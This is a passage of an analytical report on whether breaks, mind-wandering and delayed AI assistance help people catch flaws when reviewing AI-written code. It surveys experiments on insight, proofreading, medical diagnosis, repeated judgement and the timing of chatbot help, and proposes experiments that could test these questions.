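Fifteen minutes in a laboratory may be too short, and listing uses for a brick too dull, to show the effects of mind-wandering. In *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) studied people working on their own problems. Every evening for two weeks, 45 physicists and 53 professional writers described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and what they had been doing and thinking when it came. A second study followed 27 physicists and 60 writers for a week.

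Gable and colleagues counted an idea as the product of mind-wandering only if the person had been doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something else. About a fifth of ideas met that test, 19.9 per cent in the first study and 19.2 per cent in the second. The share was higher for ideas about stalled problems (26 per cent in the first study and 20 per cent in the second) than for ideas about problems that were going steadily (14 and 9 per cent).

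People can report fairly well where they were when an idea came to them, especially on the same evening, but not what would have happened otherwise. As Gable and colleagues acknowledge, some ideas will come outside work simply because people spend much of the day there. Four-fifths of the ideas still came while people were working or thinking about the problem. A sudden idea may also give people the false impression that they had been stuck.

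In both studies, people rated ideas that had felt like "aha" moments as more creative and more important than their other ideas. When they rated the same ideas again three or six months later, their ratings of the "aha" ideas had fallen more than their ratings of the others. A reviewer who messages a colleague from the bus about sudden realisations should expect some of them to be false alarms.

If reviewing worked like physics and writing, the worry about assistants would be serious. In the model from the previous section, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of flaws at first reading. For a fifth of her catches to come later, *q* would have to be 0.375, and halving it would increase missed flaws by 30 per cent. But physicists and writers work on an unfinished problem for months, while a reviewer approves a change and moves on to the next. Gable and colleagues also asked only for creative ideas.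 The same diary method would suit reviewers if they were asked each evening whether they had realised that something they approved was wrong.

### Sleep

The evidence on sleep is mixed. Baird and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Cai and colleagues in which people who had REM sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreams, became better at combining unrelated information to solve problems. Cai and colleagues credited REM sleep rather than the break. But neither sleep nor a waking break helped in the study of classical insight problems and magic tricks, which are closer to the engineer's problems.

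Sleep matters less to the worry about assistants than it might seem, because people do not use them while asleep. Even a strong benefit from sleep would be a reason to leave approvals until the next morning, and a reason to limit assistants only if they kept people up late.

### From producing ideas to spotting errors

These results support scheduling a second look more than they support protecting reviewers' daydreaming. The evidence that breaks help on average comes from well over a hundred studies, while the evidence for mind-wandering is largely one experiment that other researchers could not confirm.

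It is harder to say how much a second look would help people find flaws, because the largest benefits come from tasks that reward producing ideas. In the brick task, an odd idea earns credit and a bad one isn't penalized. In a review, missing a real fault and reporting a false one both do harm. Suppose the engineer lists eight possible faults in the seat-selling code before a break and four more after it. The break was worth taking if one of the four is the double sale, but if all four are imaginary, she has wasted a colleague's afternoon. A break that makes people more inventive could lead them to suspect more faults without making them better at telling which are real.

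Of the mind-wandering studies, one by Tan and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people notice something unprompted. Participants applied two simple rules to strings of digits, giving seven responses for each string. They could take a shortcut if they noticed that the final response always matched the second. They worked through 90 strings, took a break, and then worked through 300 more. Those who discovered the shortcut after the break had reported more mind-wandering during it than those who never found it. This task resembles the engineer's realisation more than listing uses for a brick does, because people had to see a pattern in a routine they could already carry out. But Tan and colleagues did not control how much anyone's mind wandered, and people whose minds wander more may differ in other ways that help them spot patterns.

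## Experiments on finding errors after a delay

Proofreading is closer to the engineer's job than listing uses for a brick is, but proofreading experiments only weakly support the idea that time away helps. Studies in which people judge the same case twice suggest that a second look can catch mistakes, but that being able to examine the case again may matter more than how long they wait.

### Writers proofreading their own essays

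Writers often hear that they should set a draft aside before checking it, because they tend to see what they meant to write instead of what is on the page. In 1993, psychologists tested whether people are worse at proofreading their own work than someone else's. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later they proofread either their own essay or someone else's, which was either new to them or one they had already read in an error-free version. A typical error was "student like" for "student life", which a spelling checker would miss.

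People found fewer errors in essays they had written 20 minutes earlier than in unfamiliar ones. But they found more errors in someone else's essay if they had read it beforehand, so familiarity with the text does not explain why they missed errors in their own.

In a second experiment, the gap between writing and proofreading was two weeks. The researchers concluded that the writers' handicap probably came from extreme familiarity rather than from having produced the words. That favours waiting, since familiarity fades. However, each experiment used a single delay, and participants were not randomly assigned to wait 20 minutes or two weeks, so a difference between the two sets of results could have other causes. The first experiment also had no group that proofread immediately after writing, so it cannot show whether a 20-minute break helps.

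Another experiment did compare two delays. Twenty-seven high-school students each wrote two compositions, then revised one the next day and the other a month later. They changed almost nothing after a day, but after a month they added words, revised more of the substance and produced better texts. The gain appeared among students whose first versions had been weak. This is encouraging, but the students may have learned something about writing during that month, and a better composition doesn't necessarily have fewer errors. Most firms also could not hold back a change to a booking system for a month.

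### When knowing the text helps

Other experiments support the finding that a preview helps. In *Proofreading familiar text*, people found errors both faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. The paper attributes this to more efficient processing. Someone who follows the text with less effort has more attention left for the spelling. In *Processing Changes Across Reading Encounters*, Levy, Newell and colleagues found that people read a passage faster each time but remained just as able to spot misspellings that produced non-words.

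Even writers can benefit from familiarity with their own text. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012) asked 36 people to write an essay and then search both it and a stranger's essay for a particular letter. In this task, people usually overlook the letter in very common words such as "the", but the participants did so less often in their own essays.

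Familiarity may both free attention and create expectations, which would reconcile these results. Freed attention would help readers catch misspellings, which look wrong in any context. Expectations would make readers miss a real word that resembles the right one, and they should be strongest in the person who chose the words. In line with this explanation, people proofread a passage more accurately after typing it out, but after writing an essay based on it they were only faster. However, when a computer program replaced small words with other real words, the errors seemed to stand out more in passages that people had written themselves, which the explanation doesn't predict.

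Readers also overlook errors in text they have never seen, such as a missing "the" or two swapped words. In a review he co-wrote, the psychologist Adrian Staub endorses the idea that this happens partly through rational inference, as readers work out what the writer must have meant. A code reviewer may do something similar on a larger scale. Once she has decided that the code sells a seat to a customer, she may read each line as a sensible step towards that.

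But these experiments mostly concern wrong letters and words in short texts. The double sale is a different kind of error, because every line of the seat-selling code is correct as written. Rereading the code might help the engineer notice a mistyped variable name, but she could still picture only one customer. To help her find the double sale, a delay would have to make her less committed to her interpretation of the code, and forgetting its exact wording would do little.

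### Whether the user of an AI draft is its author

The writers' handicap in finding errors should not affect a reviewer who receives a finished change from a colleague's AI assistant, because that reviewer neither wrote it nor has seen it before. It is less clear whether the handicap affects someone who also did not write the text but has prompted a draft, read it, asked for changes and read it again.

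Like the people who had previewed someone else's essay, she has read the sentences without composing them, and the proofreading results suggest that this should help her find slips. But she also decided what the draft should do, which makes her closer to the author in that respect. If her request left out the case of two simultaneous customers, she may leave it out again when she checks the result. Time away might weaken her useful memory of the wording more than it weakens the assumption that shaped her request.

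Repeated revision can also introduce errors into code that a reviewer has already checked. Suppose the assistant's second version of the code reserves the seat before taking the payment, and its fifth version, written to fix something else, reverses the order. A reviewer who checked the order in the second version may remember it as settled. If so, she is remembering code that has since changed, and she would do better to read the final version from the start.

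An experiment could test how similar people who prompt and revise a draft are to authors in the errors they miss. Half the participants would prompt and revise a draft, and the other half would receive the same draft from someone else. The experimenter would plant equal numbers of slips and faulty conclusions, then have participants check the draft either at once or the next day. If the prompters missed more of the faulty conclusions than the other group when checking at once, but not the next day, that would support a delay before people review drafts they have commissioned.

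### Doctors who reconsider a diagnosis

Diagnosis resembles the search for subtle flaws more than proofreading does, because a wrong diagnosis can look reasonable until someone compares it with the evidence. In *Think twice*, Mamede, Hautz and Berendonk (2020) had internal medicine physicians in Switzerland diagnose difficult written cases and then return to each case to give a final diagnosis. The final diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the first ones. It made no difference whether the physicians had to compare their first diagnosis with the evidence in the case or simply revise it.

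A similar exercise did not make medical students more accurate in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. They kept their original diagnosis in 83 per cent of cases, even though they could often name the correct alternative. When they changed their minds, they were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to correct a wrong one. The Swiss physicians were candidates for a specialist certification exam, so they may have known enough to tell a good second thought from a bad one. A reviewer who knows little about programs with many simultaneous users may be in the students' position.

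Neither study shows incubation, since the researchers compared ways of reflecting, not lengths of delay. The physicians' gain could come entirely from spending more time on the case.

A smaller experiment bears more directly on the engineer's walk. Sibbald, de Bruin and Cavalcanti (2013), in *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?*, had trainee doctors examine a heart simulator and then work through a checklist of the main parts of the examination. The checklist improved the diagnoses of those who could go back to the simulator afterwards, but not of those who had to rely on memory.

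The engineer on her way home also relies on memory, and she would have to reopen the code to check any detail she had not taken in. This is another reason to expect a scheduled second reading to help more than a walk.

### Whether a longer gap makes the second look better

In experiments on what psychologists call the "crowd within", people answer the same question twice. *Measuring the crowd within again* recounts the original study, by Vul and Pashler. People guessed the answers to eight general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly had to make a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Averaging helped more in another group, who made their second guesses three weeks later.

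The reason is that errors cancel only if they differ. Suppose that a person's guesses scatter around the truth with variance σ², and that the errors in her two guesses have correlation ρ. Then:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If she makes the same error twice, ρ is 1 and averaging does not reduce the variance. If ρ is 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by 10 per cent, and if a delay lowers ρ to 0.4, averaging reduces it by 30 per cent. On this account, a delay works by making the second attempt less like the first, for example because she has forgotten her earlier answer, and it can work even if she makes no progress on the question in between.

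The same logic applies to a reviewer who reads a change twice, except that she reports any flaw she sees on either reading instead of averaging. If she misses 40 per cent of flaws on each reading and the two readings are independent, she misses only 16 per cent overall. If her second reading repeats her first exactly, she still misses 40 per cent. Real second readings will fall somewhere between these extremes, and the argument for a delay depends on how much more independent it makes them.

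*Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* found no clear advantage in waiting before judging faces again. People judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same stranger, and later judged the same pairs again. Combining two decisions by one person improved a standard measure of accuracy by 5 to 6 per cent, and adding a third improved it further. But people who repeated the task over several days did not gain significantly more than those who repeated it within minutes. Combining decisions from different people helped more than combining one person's decisions.

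Face matching is more like reviewing than answering trivia questions is, because the person can see the evidence each time. That may be why the delay mattered so little. Someone who looks at the photographs again can notice new details after five minutes, whereas someone guessing at a fact can only consult her memory, which still contains her first guess.

Skill may reduce the benefit further. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people to estimate how many asterisks, between 50 and 100, appeared on a screen. Averaging each person's repeated estimates improved accuracy among untrained people. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people became much more accurate, but each person's estimates varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, although averaging across different people still did. Fiechter and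 Kornell infer that experts should consult others instead of asking themselves twice, but professional experts have far more training than 12 rounds of estimating asterisks.

Real experts are not always so consistent. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* gives the example of a physician who classifies a mass on a mammogram as cancerous and later classifies the same image as benign. One of the two judgements must be wrong, but the reversal doesn't show which. A firm that schedules second readings therefore needs a rule for resolving disagreements, such as asking a third person or writing a test that would expose the suspected flaw, as the engineer could do by simulating two customers.

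### A second person

Radiology has much larger studies of second looks, usually by a different person. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists independently read each of 99,013 screening mammograms. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82, which raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. The second reader also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer, so about 13 per cent of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21 per cent of the first reader's.

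Second readers of other kinds of scan have found even more to correct or dispute. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* covers 46 studies. In one, radiologists who reread the scans of 105 badly injured patients found that the first reading had missed 280 of 765 injuries, 31 of them major. In another, a second reader disagreed with 30 per cent of 512 reports on abdominal and pelvic injuries, but the disagreement changed the patient's care in only 2.3 per cent of cases.

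These figures provide little evidence about incubation, because the second reader had never worked on the case. They do provide a benchmark for judging the value of a pause, since a second person brings different assumptions as well as fresh attention, and needs no delay. The Claude Code team's second review agent applies the same idea, but it will add little if both agents tend to overlook the same things.

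### Drifting during a check

The breaks discussed so far came between two looks, but people's minds can also wander while they are reading or monitoring, and they usually detect less when this happens. Most readers have reached the bottom of a page and realised that they took in none of it. *Eye movements during mindless reading* describes such lapses as a potentially significant source of reading difficulty and suggests that it would help to identify them as they happen. Readers often fail to notice them, so a reviewer can believe she has read code that she only looked at.

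Mind-wandering can therefore help a reviewer between checks, when the code is already in her memory and she isn't reading anything she could miss. It can hurt during a check, because each stray thought takes attention from whatever she is looking at. The loss can be large when a flaw lies in the relation between two lines, because she has to take in both.

The invented reviewer in the earlier model catches 60 per cent of flaws at first reading and later notices a tenth of the rest, for a total of 64 per cent. Suppose her mind now wanders for a tenth of her reading time, and each flaw depends on two separate lines. She takes in both lines 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so her first reading catches 0.60 × 0.81, or about 49 per cent, of flaws. Her total falls to about 54 per cent. To return to 64 per cent, she would have to notice 30 per cent of the missed flaws later instead of 10 per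 cent. If her lapses always covered both lines or neither, her total would be about 59 per cent, and she would still need to more than double her later catches to reach 64 per cent.

Lapses of attention are harder to recover from when supervising automation in real time than when reading. A reader who notices her mind wandering can go back a page, but someone watching an AI agent delete files may have only that moment to respond. Her mind can easily wander during long stretches in which the agent does nothing wrong. Unfilled time is part of the problem here, because a supervisor who only watches has plenty of it while she needs to be attentive.

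A break from such work may help by letting people rest. An inspector on a production line never sees the same part again, so if she catches more defects after a break, incubation cannot be the reason. The same is true of a reviewer who returns from lunch to a new set of changes.

This is a reason to keep assistants' notifications and unrelated chats out of the reading itself, whatever reviewers do afterwards. An interruption during the check takes attention away from it, just as a stray thought does.

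## Experiments that change when AI help arrives

A firm could protect some of its reviewers' thinking by withholding the assistant until they have worked alone for a while. Researchers have tested such delays in several experiments, mostly with people writing essays or thinking up products. Working alone first seems to help when people have plenty of time but hurt when they have little. However, participants kept working on the task while they waited for the assistant, so the results are about the order of work rather than incubation.

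### Writing an essay, then checking AI passages

The experiment by Su and colleagues, from October 2026, comes closest to a reviewer's job. Its 398 participants first wrote at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources, two favourable and two critical. They then judged eight short passages that an AI had written from the same sources. Four of the eight passages were flawed. Participants could look at the sources again, but they had no AI help with the judging. Everyone therefore did the same checking, and only the help available during the earlier writing differed:

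- The no-AI group wrote alone.
- The chatbot group could have an AI write text for them from the start.
- The engagement group started with an AI tutor that gave guidance but would not write the essay. They could switch to the AI that writes text once their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it.
- The time-matched group started with the same tutor and could switch after a set time, however little they had written.

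Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 61.6 to 66.4 per cent, where approving every passage would have scored 50. The engagement group did not differ significantly from the chatbot group or the time-matched group. Participants caught only 779 of the 1,592 flawed passages they saw (49 per cent), although nearly all had degrees, they had the sources in front of them, and their task was to say whether each passage was sound. This would make *a*, the share of flaws caught at first reading in the earlier model, about 0.49 instead of the invented 0.60.

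The groups differed more in how well they understood the flaws they caught. Participants had to say whether a flawed passage misreported the evidence or drew an unwarranted conclusion from it. The engagement group classified 90.4 per cent of their detected flaws correctly, against 78.1 per cent for the chatbot group, a significant difference. This matters because a reviewer can do little with a vague feeling that something is wrong. But these percentages cover only the flaws that people noticed, and the two groups may have noticed different ones. The engagement group caught and correctly classified 44.2 per cent of all the flawed passages, against 38.3 per cent for the chatbot group, which was not a significant difference.

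The engagement group also spent almost five minutes less on checking than the chatbot group, with no loss of accuracy. They had already spent almost five minutes longer on their essays, so the total time was the same. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages Su and colleagues report.

| Group | Minutes writing | Minutes checking | Flawed passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | 45% |
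| Chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 49% |
| Engagement | 28.0 | 17.4 | 49% |
| Time-matched | 27.6 | 20.3 | 53% |

Su and colleagues suggest that people who let the AI write had put off understanding the sources, and had to catch up when they judged the passages. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the no-AI group well. They had done all the reading and writing themselves, so they should have checked quickly and well, but they took about as long as the chatbot group and caught the fewest flaws. The planned tests compared the engagement group only with the chatbot and time-matched groups, so the no-AI results are descriptive and may reflect chance. Still, they give no sign that having a chatbot made people worse at checking than working alone. The chatbot group also didn't rush the checking, although other researchers have reported that people persist less after using AI.

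The engagement group may have checked faster because the tutor had taken them through the sources, rather than because the delay made them form a view first. People in that group sent the AI an average of 7.7 messages, four-fifths of them to the tutor, while people in the chatbot group sent an average of 3.4. Of the 98 people who earned access to the AI that writes text, only 46 used it. A group with only the tutor would have helped to separate the two explanations.

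The experiment could also have missed effects that a firm would care about. It had about 100 people in each group and four flawed passages per person, so it had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly ten percentage points or more in the share of flaws caught.

### Whether waiting is enough

Su and colleagues added the time-matched group to test whether a delay helps by itself. Each member waited the same number of minutes for access to the text-writing AI as a particular member of the engagement group. The two groups should do equally well if the delay is what matters, but the engagement group should do better if the benefit depends on forming a position.

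The results are mixed. The time-matched group took almost three minutes longer to check the passages, a significant difference. They correctly classified 83.6 per cent of the flaws they detected, against 90.4 per cent in the engagement group, a difference that just missed significance (*p* = 0.051). But they also detected slightly more flaws, so the two groups caught and correctly classified almost the same share of all flawed passages (44.7 per cent against the engagement group's 44.2).

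The comparison also has serious faults. Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group later and separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to the groups. Only 60 of its 94 members got the AI that writes text before they handed in their essays. Of the other 34, 12 finished before their scheduled time, eight were paired with people who had never earned access, and 14 missed out because a timer wrongly stopped at 20 minutes.

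Of the 60 who did get access, 38 had not yet written both a position and an argument, and 16 of those had written nothing. To some extent the comparison was meant to show this, since time can pass without anyone engaging with the task. But an empty draft is hard to interpret, because the participant might have been reading the sources closely, talking to the tutor or making tea. Making tea would have been something like a break, but one taken before doing much work on the essay rather than after.

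A firm could hide the assistant's summary of the seat-selling code for ten minutes, or until the engineer has written down one way selling a seat could go wrong. The argument for the second is stronger, because it ensures that she has thought about the code. Su and colleagues' results favour it on speed and perhaps on classification, but not on the number of flaws caught.

### Ten minutes or thirty

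Reviewers often lack the time to form a view first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when AI help arrived and how much time participants had. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding on a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused in return for an end to lawsuits against it. They were given seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and had to write an essay defending their decision.

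Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for invented content, writing errors and repetition. Afterwards, participants summarised from memory as many of the seven documents as they could.

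| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Documents recalled, 10 min | Documents recalled, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

Given ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays. They scored significantly higher than people who got it for the last third, but not significantly higher than people who never had it. Given 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups differed significantly. The 1.25-point gap between people who never had the chatbot and those who had it early would probably have been significant if it had been the only comparison, but it was not significant after correcting for comparisons between all six pairs of groups.

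The strongest result is that the effect of when people got help depended on how much time they had (*p* < 0.001). The evidence that early help loses its advantage when people have more time is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The only significant difference in recall was that, with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered less than people who never had it. The same two groups also differed in judging how trustworthy the documents were, a task closer to a reviewer's work than counting arguments. Those who had the chatbot throughout judged 34 per cent correctly, against 44 per cent for those who never had it.

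The early-access and late-access groups with 30 minutes are especially useful for studying order, because both had ten minutes with the chatbot and 20 minutes without it. The late group scored 1.26 points higher on average, though the difference was again not significant. Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. Having 30 minutes instead of ten added 1.80 such arguments per person with late access, but only 0.28 with early access. After reading the chatbot's replies, people seemed to find it hard to think of other arguments, even with 20 minutes to themselves.

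This resembles fixation, with the chatbot's answer acting as the misleading clue. If it was fixation, a break might have helped. But the early group kept working with the same documents in the same window, without a break, so we don't know what they would have thought of after one.

In the 30-minute condition, people who got the chatbot at the end wrote about as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Fifteen of the 48 essays became more balanced during the final ten minutes. Eight of those 15 writers had written only arguments against the company's offer, and they added about two each in its favour, all of which had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. The engineer might benefit in the same way if she read the code first and then asked an assistant what she had failed to consider. It could suggest the second customer, so she wouldn't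 have to wait until she thought of it herself.

A reviewer would need enough time to use the assistant's answer. Of the people who had ten minutes and got the chatbot only at the end, 38 per cent reported that they could not use it effectively. If a firm gives its reviewers ten minutes per change, hiding the assistant for the first seven would probably do more harm than good.

### Before or after the choice

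The next experiment seems to contradict the advice to work alone first. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 148 teams of three students design products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review. Some teams had an AI assistant only during the search, and others only during the selection.

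Four experts rated the proposals on a seven-point scale without knowing which teams had used AI. Teams that had the assistant during the search scored 4.88 for creativity, compared with 4.52 for teams that had it during the selection and 4.39 for teams without it. The difference between early and late help was significant, at about 0.6 standard deviations, but late help was not significantly better than no AI. Teams that had the assistant throughout did as well as those that had it only during the search, so the experiment gives no reason to remove the assistant once people start choosing.

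Huang and colleagues argue that the important moment is when people compare their options and drop most of them. Teams with early AI help had about 20 ideas at that point, while teams without early help had about four. A larger pool yields better top ideas, as long as someone sorts through it. An idea that arrives after the sorting may be accepted without being compared with others.

Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and that a team can pick its best two. The best two of four ideas will average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 will average 1.64. Now suppose a team has kept *k* ideas with an average quality of *M*, and then adds *r* new ones without comparing them with anything. If μ is the average quality of all ideas, then:

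expected quality of the submission = (*kM* + *r*μ) / (*k* + *r*)

With two ideas kept from four and two more added late, this gives (2 × 0.66 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.33. The late ideas halve the advantage the team gained by choosing. Real teams choose less well than this. In the experiment, teams that got late help did not score below teams without AI, perhaps because the assistant also helped to develop the proposals.

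The teams' activity records support the argument. During the selection stage, teams that had just received the assistant used 29 per cent of their requests to ask for new ideas, compared with 11 per cent for teams that had had it from the start. They submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI, but the experts did not rate those proposals significantly higher. Teams were also more likely to copy the assistant's late output into the submission almost word for word, without mentioning it in their chat. In those cases, at least two of the three team members had probably never discussed it.

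Two features of the experiment limit how far this applies. Huang and colleagues instructed the assistant to produce ideas during the search and to refine them during the selection, so early and late help differed in type as well as timing. They also told teams that quantity would count a little, which gave the teams a reason to keep ideas they had not examined. A code reviewer has no such reason to keep a doubtful line unless her firm judges her by how many changes she approves.

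The engineer's work has both stages. She first thinks of ways the code could fail, then decides which are real. An assistant's list of possible failures is most useful before she decides what to investigate, and she could write her own list first. Any code the assistant changes after her review needs another review.

Work on writers supports putting one's own ideas first. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments for a health claim, for example that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use an AI from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own first. The second group's ideas overlapped significantly less with the AI's. That group also wrote more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.063).

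Part of the result comes from the design, because anyone who writes three ideas before seeing the AI's suggestions cannot have copied those three, and cannot hand in fewer than three unless they delete some. The delay was also short, since the half who wrote first spent about 12 minutes on the whole task, only two minutes more than the others. As Huang and colleagues point out, both halves saw the AI's ideas before making any final selection. Qin and colleagues' finding that early help pulls people towards the AI's ideas therefore does not conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that late help can bring in ideas that nobody has sorted.

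Overlap with the AI may be a bigger problem for oversight than for creativity. A team that takes a good product idea from an assistant still has a good product, but a reviewer who relies on the assistant that wrote the code to understand it may miss the same problems the assistant missed, in which case her review adds little. Huang and colleagues also found a weakness in using AI as the judge. The judgments of a panel of ten language models reflected the benefit of having an assistant, but not the drawback of getting it late.

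### Delays of a few seconds

Designers of decision tools began to hold back AI advice before chatbots became common. They borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where it means interrupting a quick judgement, for instance with a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of it. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four.

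In one version, people decided before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their decision. In another, they had to click a button to see the advice. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it, with a message on the screen that the AI was processing the picture. Other participants either saw the advice and an explanation immediately or had no AI help.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. The forcing designs raised that to 27 per cent, but people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals. The forcing designs therefore reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. Over all the meals, including those on which the AI was right, people with the forcing designs did no better than people who saw the advice immediately, and both groups did better than people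 without AI.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, which leaves open whether people gain more from making their own decision than from having to wait. Su and colleagues tried to answer this question five years later.

People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. Participants who trusted and liked a version more did worse when the AI was wrong. A reviewer who finds a delay annoying may try to avoid it, for instance by opening another assistant. In Su and colleagues' study, however, the engagement group reported more effort than the chatbot group but not significantly more frustration. Akhtar reviewed 134 interactive systems, 51 of which set the pace for the user, and argues that slowness is valuable only when people choose it. Buçinca and colleagues' button comes closest to offering that choice, and it did neither better nor worse than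 the compulsory designs.

A shorter wait may change only what people think of the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made a chatbot take 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each reply. The 240 participants used it for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague who could not concentrate. The wait did not significantly change how many requests they sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text. But people who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did, although the same model wrote them all.

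Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five said they used the time, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next question. If reviewers react the same way, a pause before the assistant's summary could make the summary seem more careful without leading anyone to read it more closely. But the effect was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and ratings of trust did not change significantly.

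Other designs use longer or more active delays. The writing tool in *Ai.llude* (2024) kept its suggestions locked for 15 minutes or until the writer had produced 150 words. Some recent experiments require more work at the moment of judgement instead of delaying the help. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received eight AI suggestions on their writing, some of them flawed, and one group had to give a written reason for accepting or rejecting each one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the same approach to AI-written plans with planted errors, such as a missing step. These designs make people examine the output for longer, which may well improve their reviewing, but they don't give people any time away from it.

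### Why these delays are not incubation

In the experiments on delayed help, the delay began before people had seen the AI's output. The experiments did not have people set the task aside, and most people spent the delay working.

| Experiment | Length of the delay | What people did during it |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Until a position and an argument were written, or a matched time | Read, wrote and questioned a tutor |
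| Zhi and colleagues | About 7 or 20 minutes | Read the documents and wrote |
| Huang and colleagues | 15 minutes | Searched for ideas as a team |
| Qin and colleagues | Until three ideas were written | Thought of ideas |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 30 seconds | Looked at the meal |
| Tan and colleagues | 2 to 20 seconds | Mostly waited |

The engineer takes her walk at a different point, after she has read the code, and it might loosen her fixed picture of a single customer. A delay before she sees the assistant's summary would instead make her less likely to take that picture from the summary. Either may help her see the flaw, but evidence that a delay prevents fixation is not evidence that a walk helps her get over it. A firm whose reviewers have no free moments could still require them to write down their own concerns before they see the assistant's summary.

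Delayed help could support incubation indirectly by giving people more preparation before a later break. None of these experiments tested this, because none followed the delay with a break and a second look.

One study, *Drag or Traction* (2026), did set out to use incubation. Designers worked on ideas for seven minutes at a time with an AI tool that presented its output in different ways. One version showed the words one at a time, a delay that the researchers based on the incubation effect. But a designer who watches an idea appear word by word is still paying attention to it. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain any differences between them.

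Real work includes longer gaps. Fortune (2024) describes an experiment in which 140 researchers at Accenture, a consulting firm, had up to 70 hours to turn ChatGPT output into two executive summaries. Many must have slept, eaten and done other work before they finished. The experiment varied how much of the text was highlighted as correct, doubtful or incomplete, but it did not vary when people took breaks, so it cannot show whether those who left the draft overnight found more errors.

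### The missing experiment

Two searches of the preprint archive arXiv and one of the wider web found no experiment in which people look at AI output, set it aside for a controlled period and then return to judge it. The searches did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, so they may have missed an experiment with doctors and diagnostic software. As far as these searches show, no one has directly tested the central claim about reviewers and incubation.

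Such a test would be fairly easy to run. It could use Su and colleagues' passages, because readers miss about half of the flaws in them. Everyone would judge the passages twice, with the same total reading time. One group would start the second look immediately. Another would first spend 20 minutes with nothing to do, and a third would spend those 20 minutes using an assistant for something unrelated, such as planning a holiday. The researchers would count the missed flaws that people caught on the second look and the sound passages that they now wrongly rejected.

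The share of missed flaws that reviewers catch in a scheduled second reading is a version of *q* from the earlier model. If people who go straight on catch 10 per cent of the flaws they missed and those who take a break catch 20 per cent, the experiment needs about 200 missed flaws in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At two missed flaws per person, that is about 100 people per group. Detecting a smaller gain, from 10 to 15 per cent, would take about 340 people per group. Comparing the empty break with the assistant-filled one would show whether it matters how reviewers spend the break.

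The engineer thought of the flaw without being asked to look again, so a scheduled second look would not capture that kind of case. The test with planted flaws suggested earlier would cover it.

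## Experiments on unaided work after using AI

An assistant could make the engineer worse at reviewing even if she kept all her breaks. To find the double sale, she has to keep thinking about a question she can't answer right away from the code. People who are used to getting answers in seconds may be less able or less willing to do that. Researchers test this by letting some people work with AI, taking it away, and comparing them with people who worked without it. In most of these experiments, people learned less when the AI did the work for them, though in some they learned more when it explained things. There is less evidence that using AI makes people give up sooner.

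### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. About half, chosen at random, had a chatbot that had been given each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then lost access to the chatbot, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

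The table shows the results for those final, unaided problems in all three experiments. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

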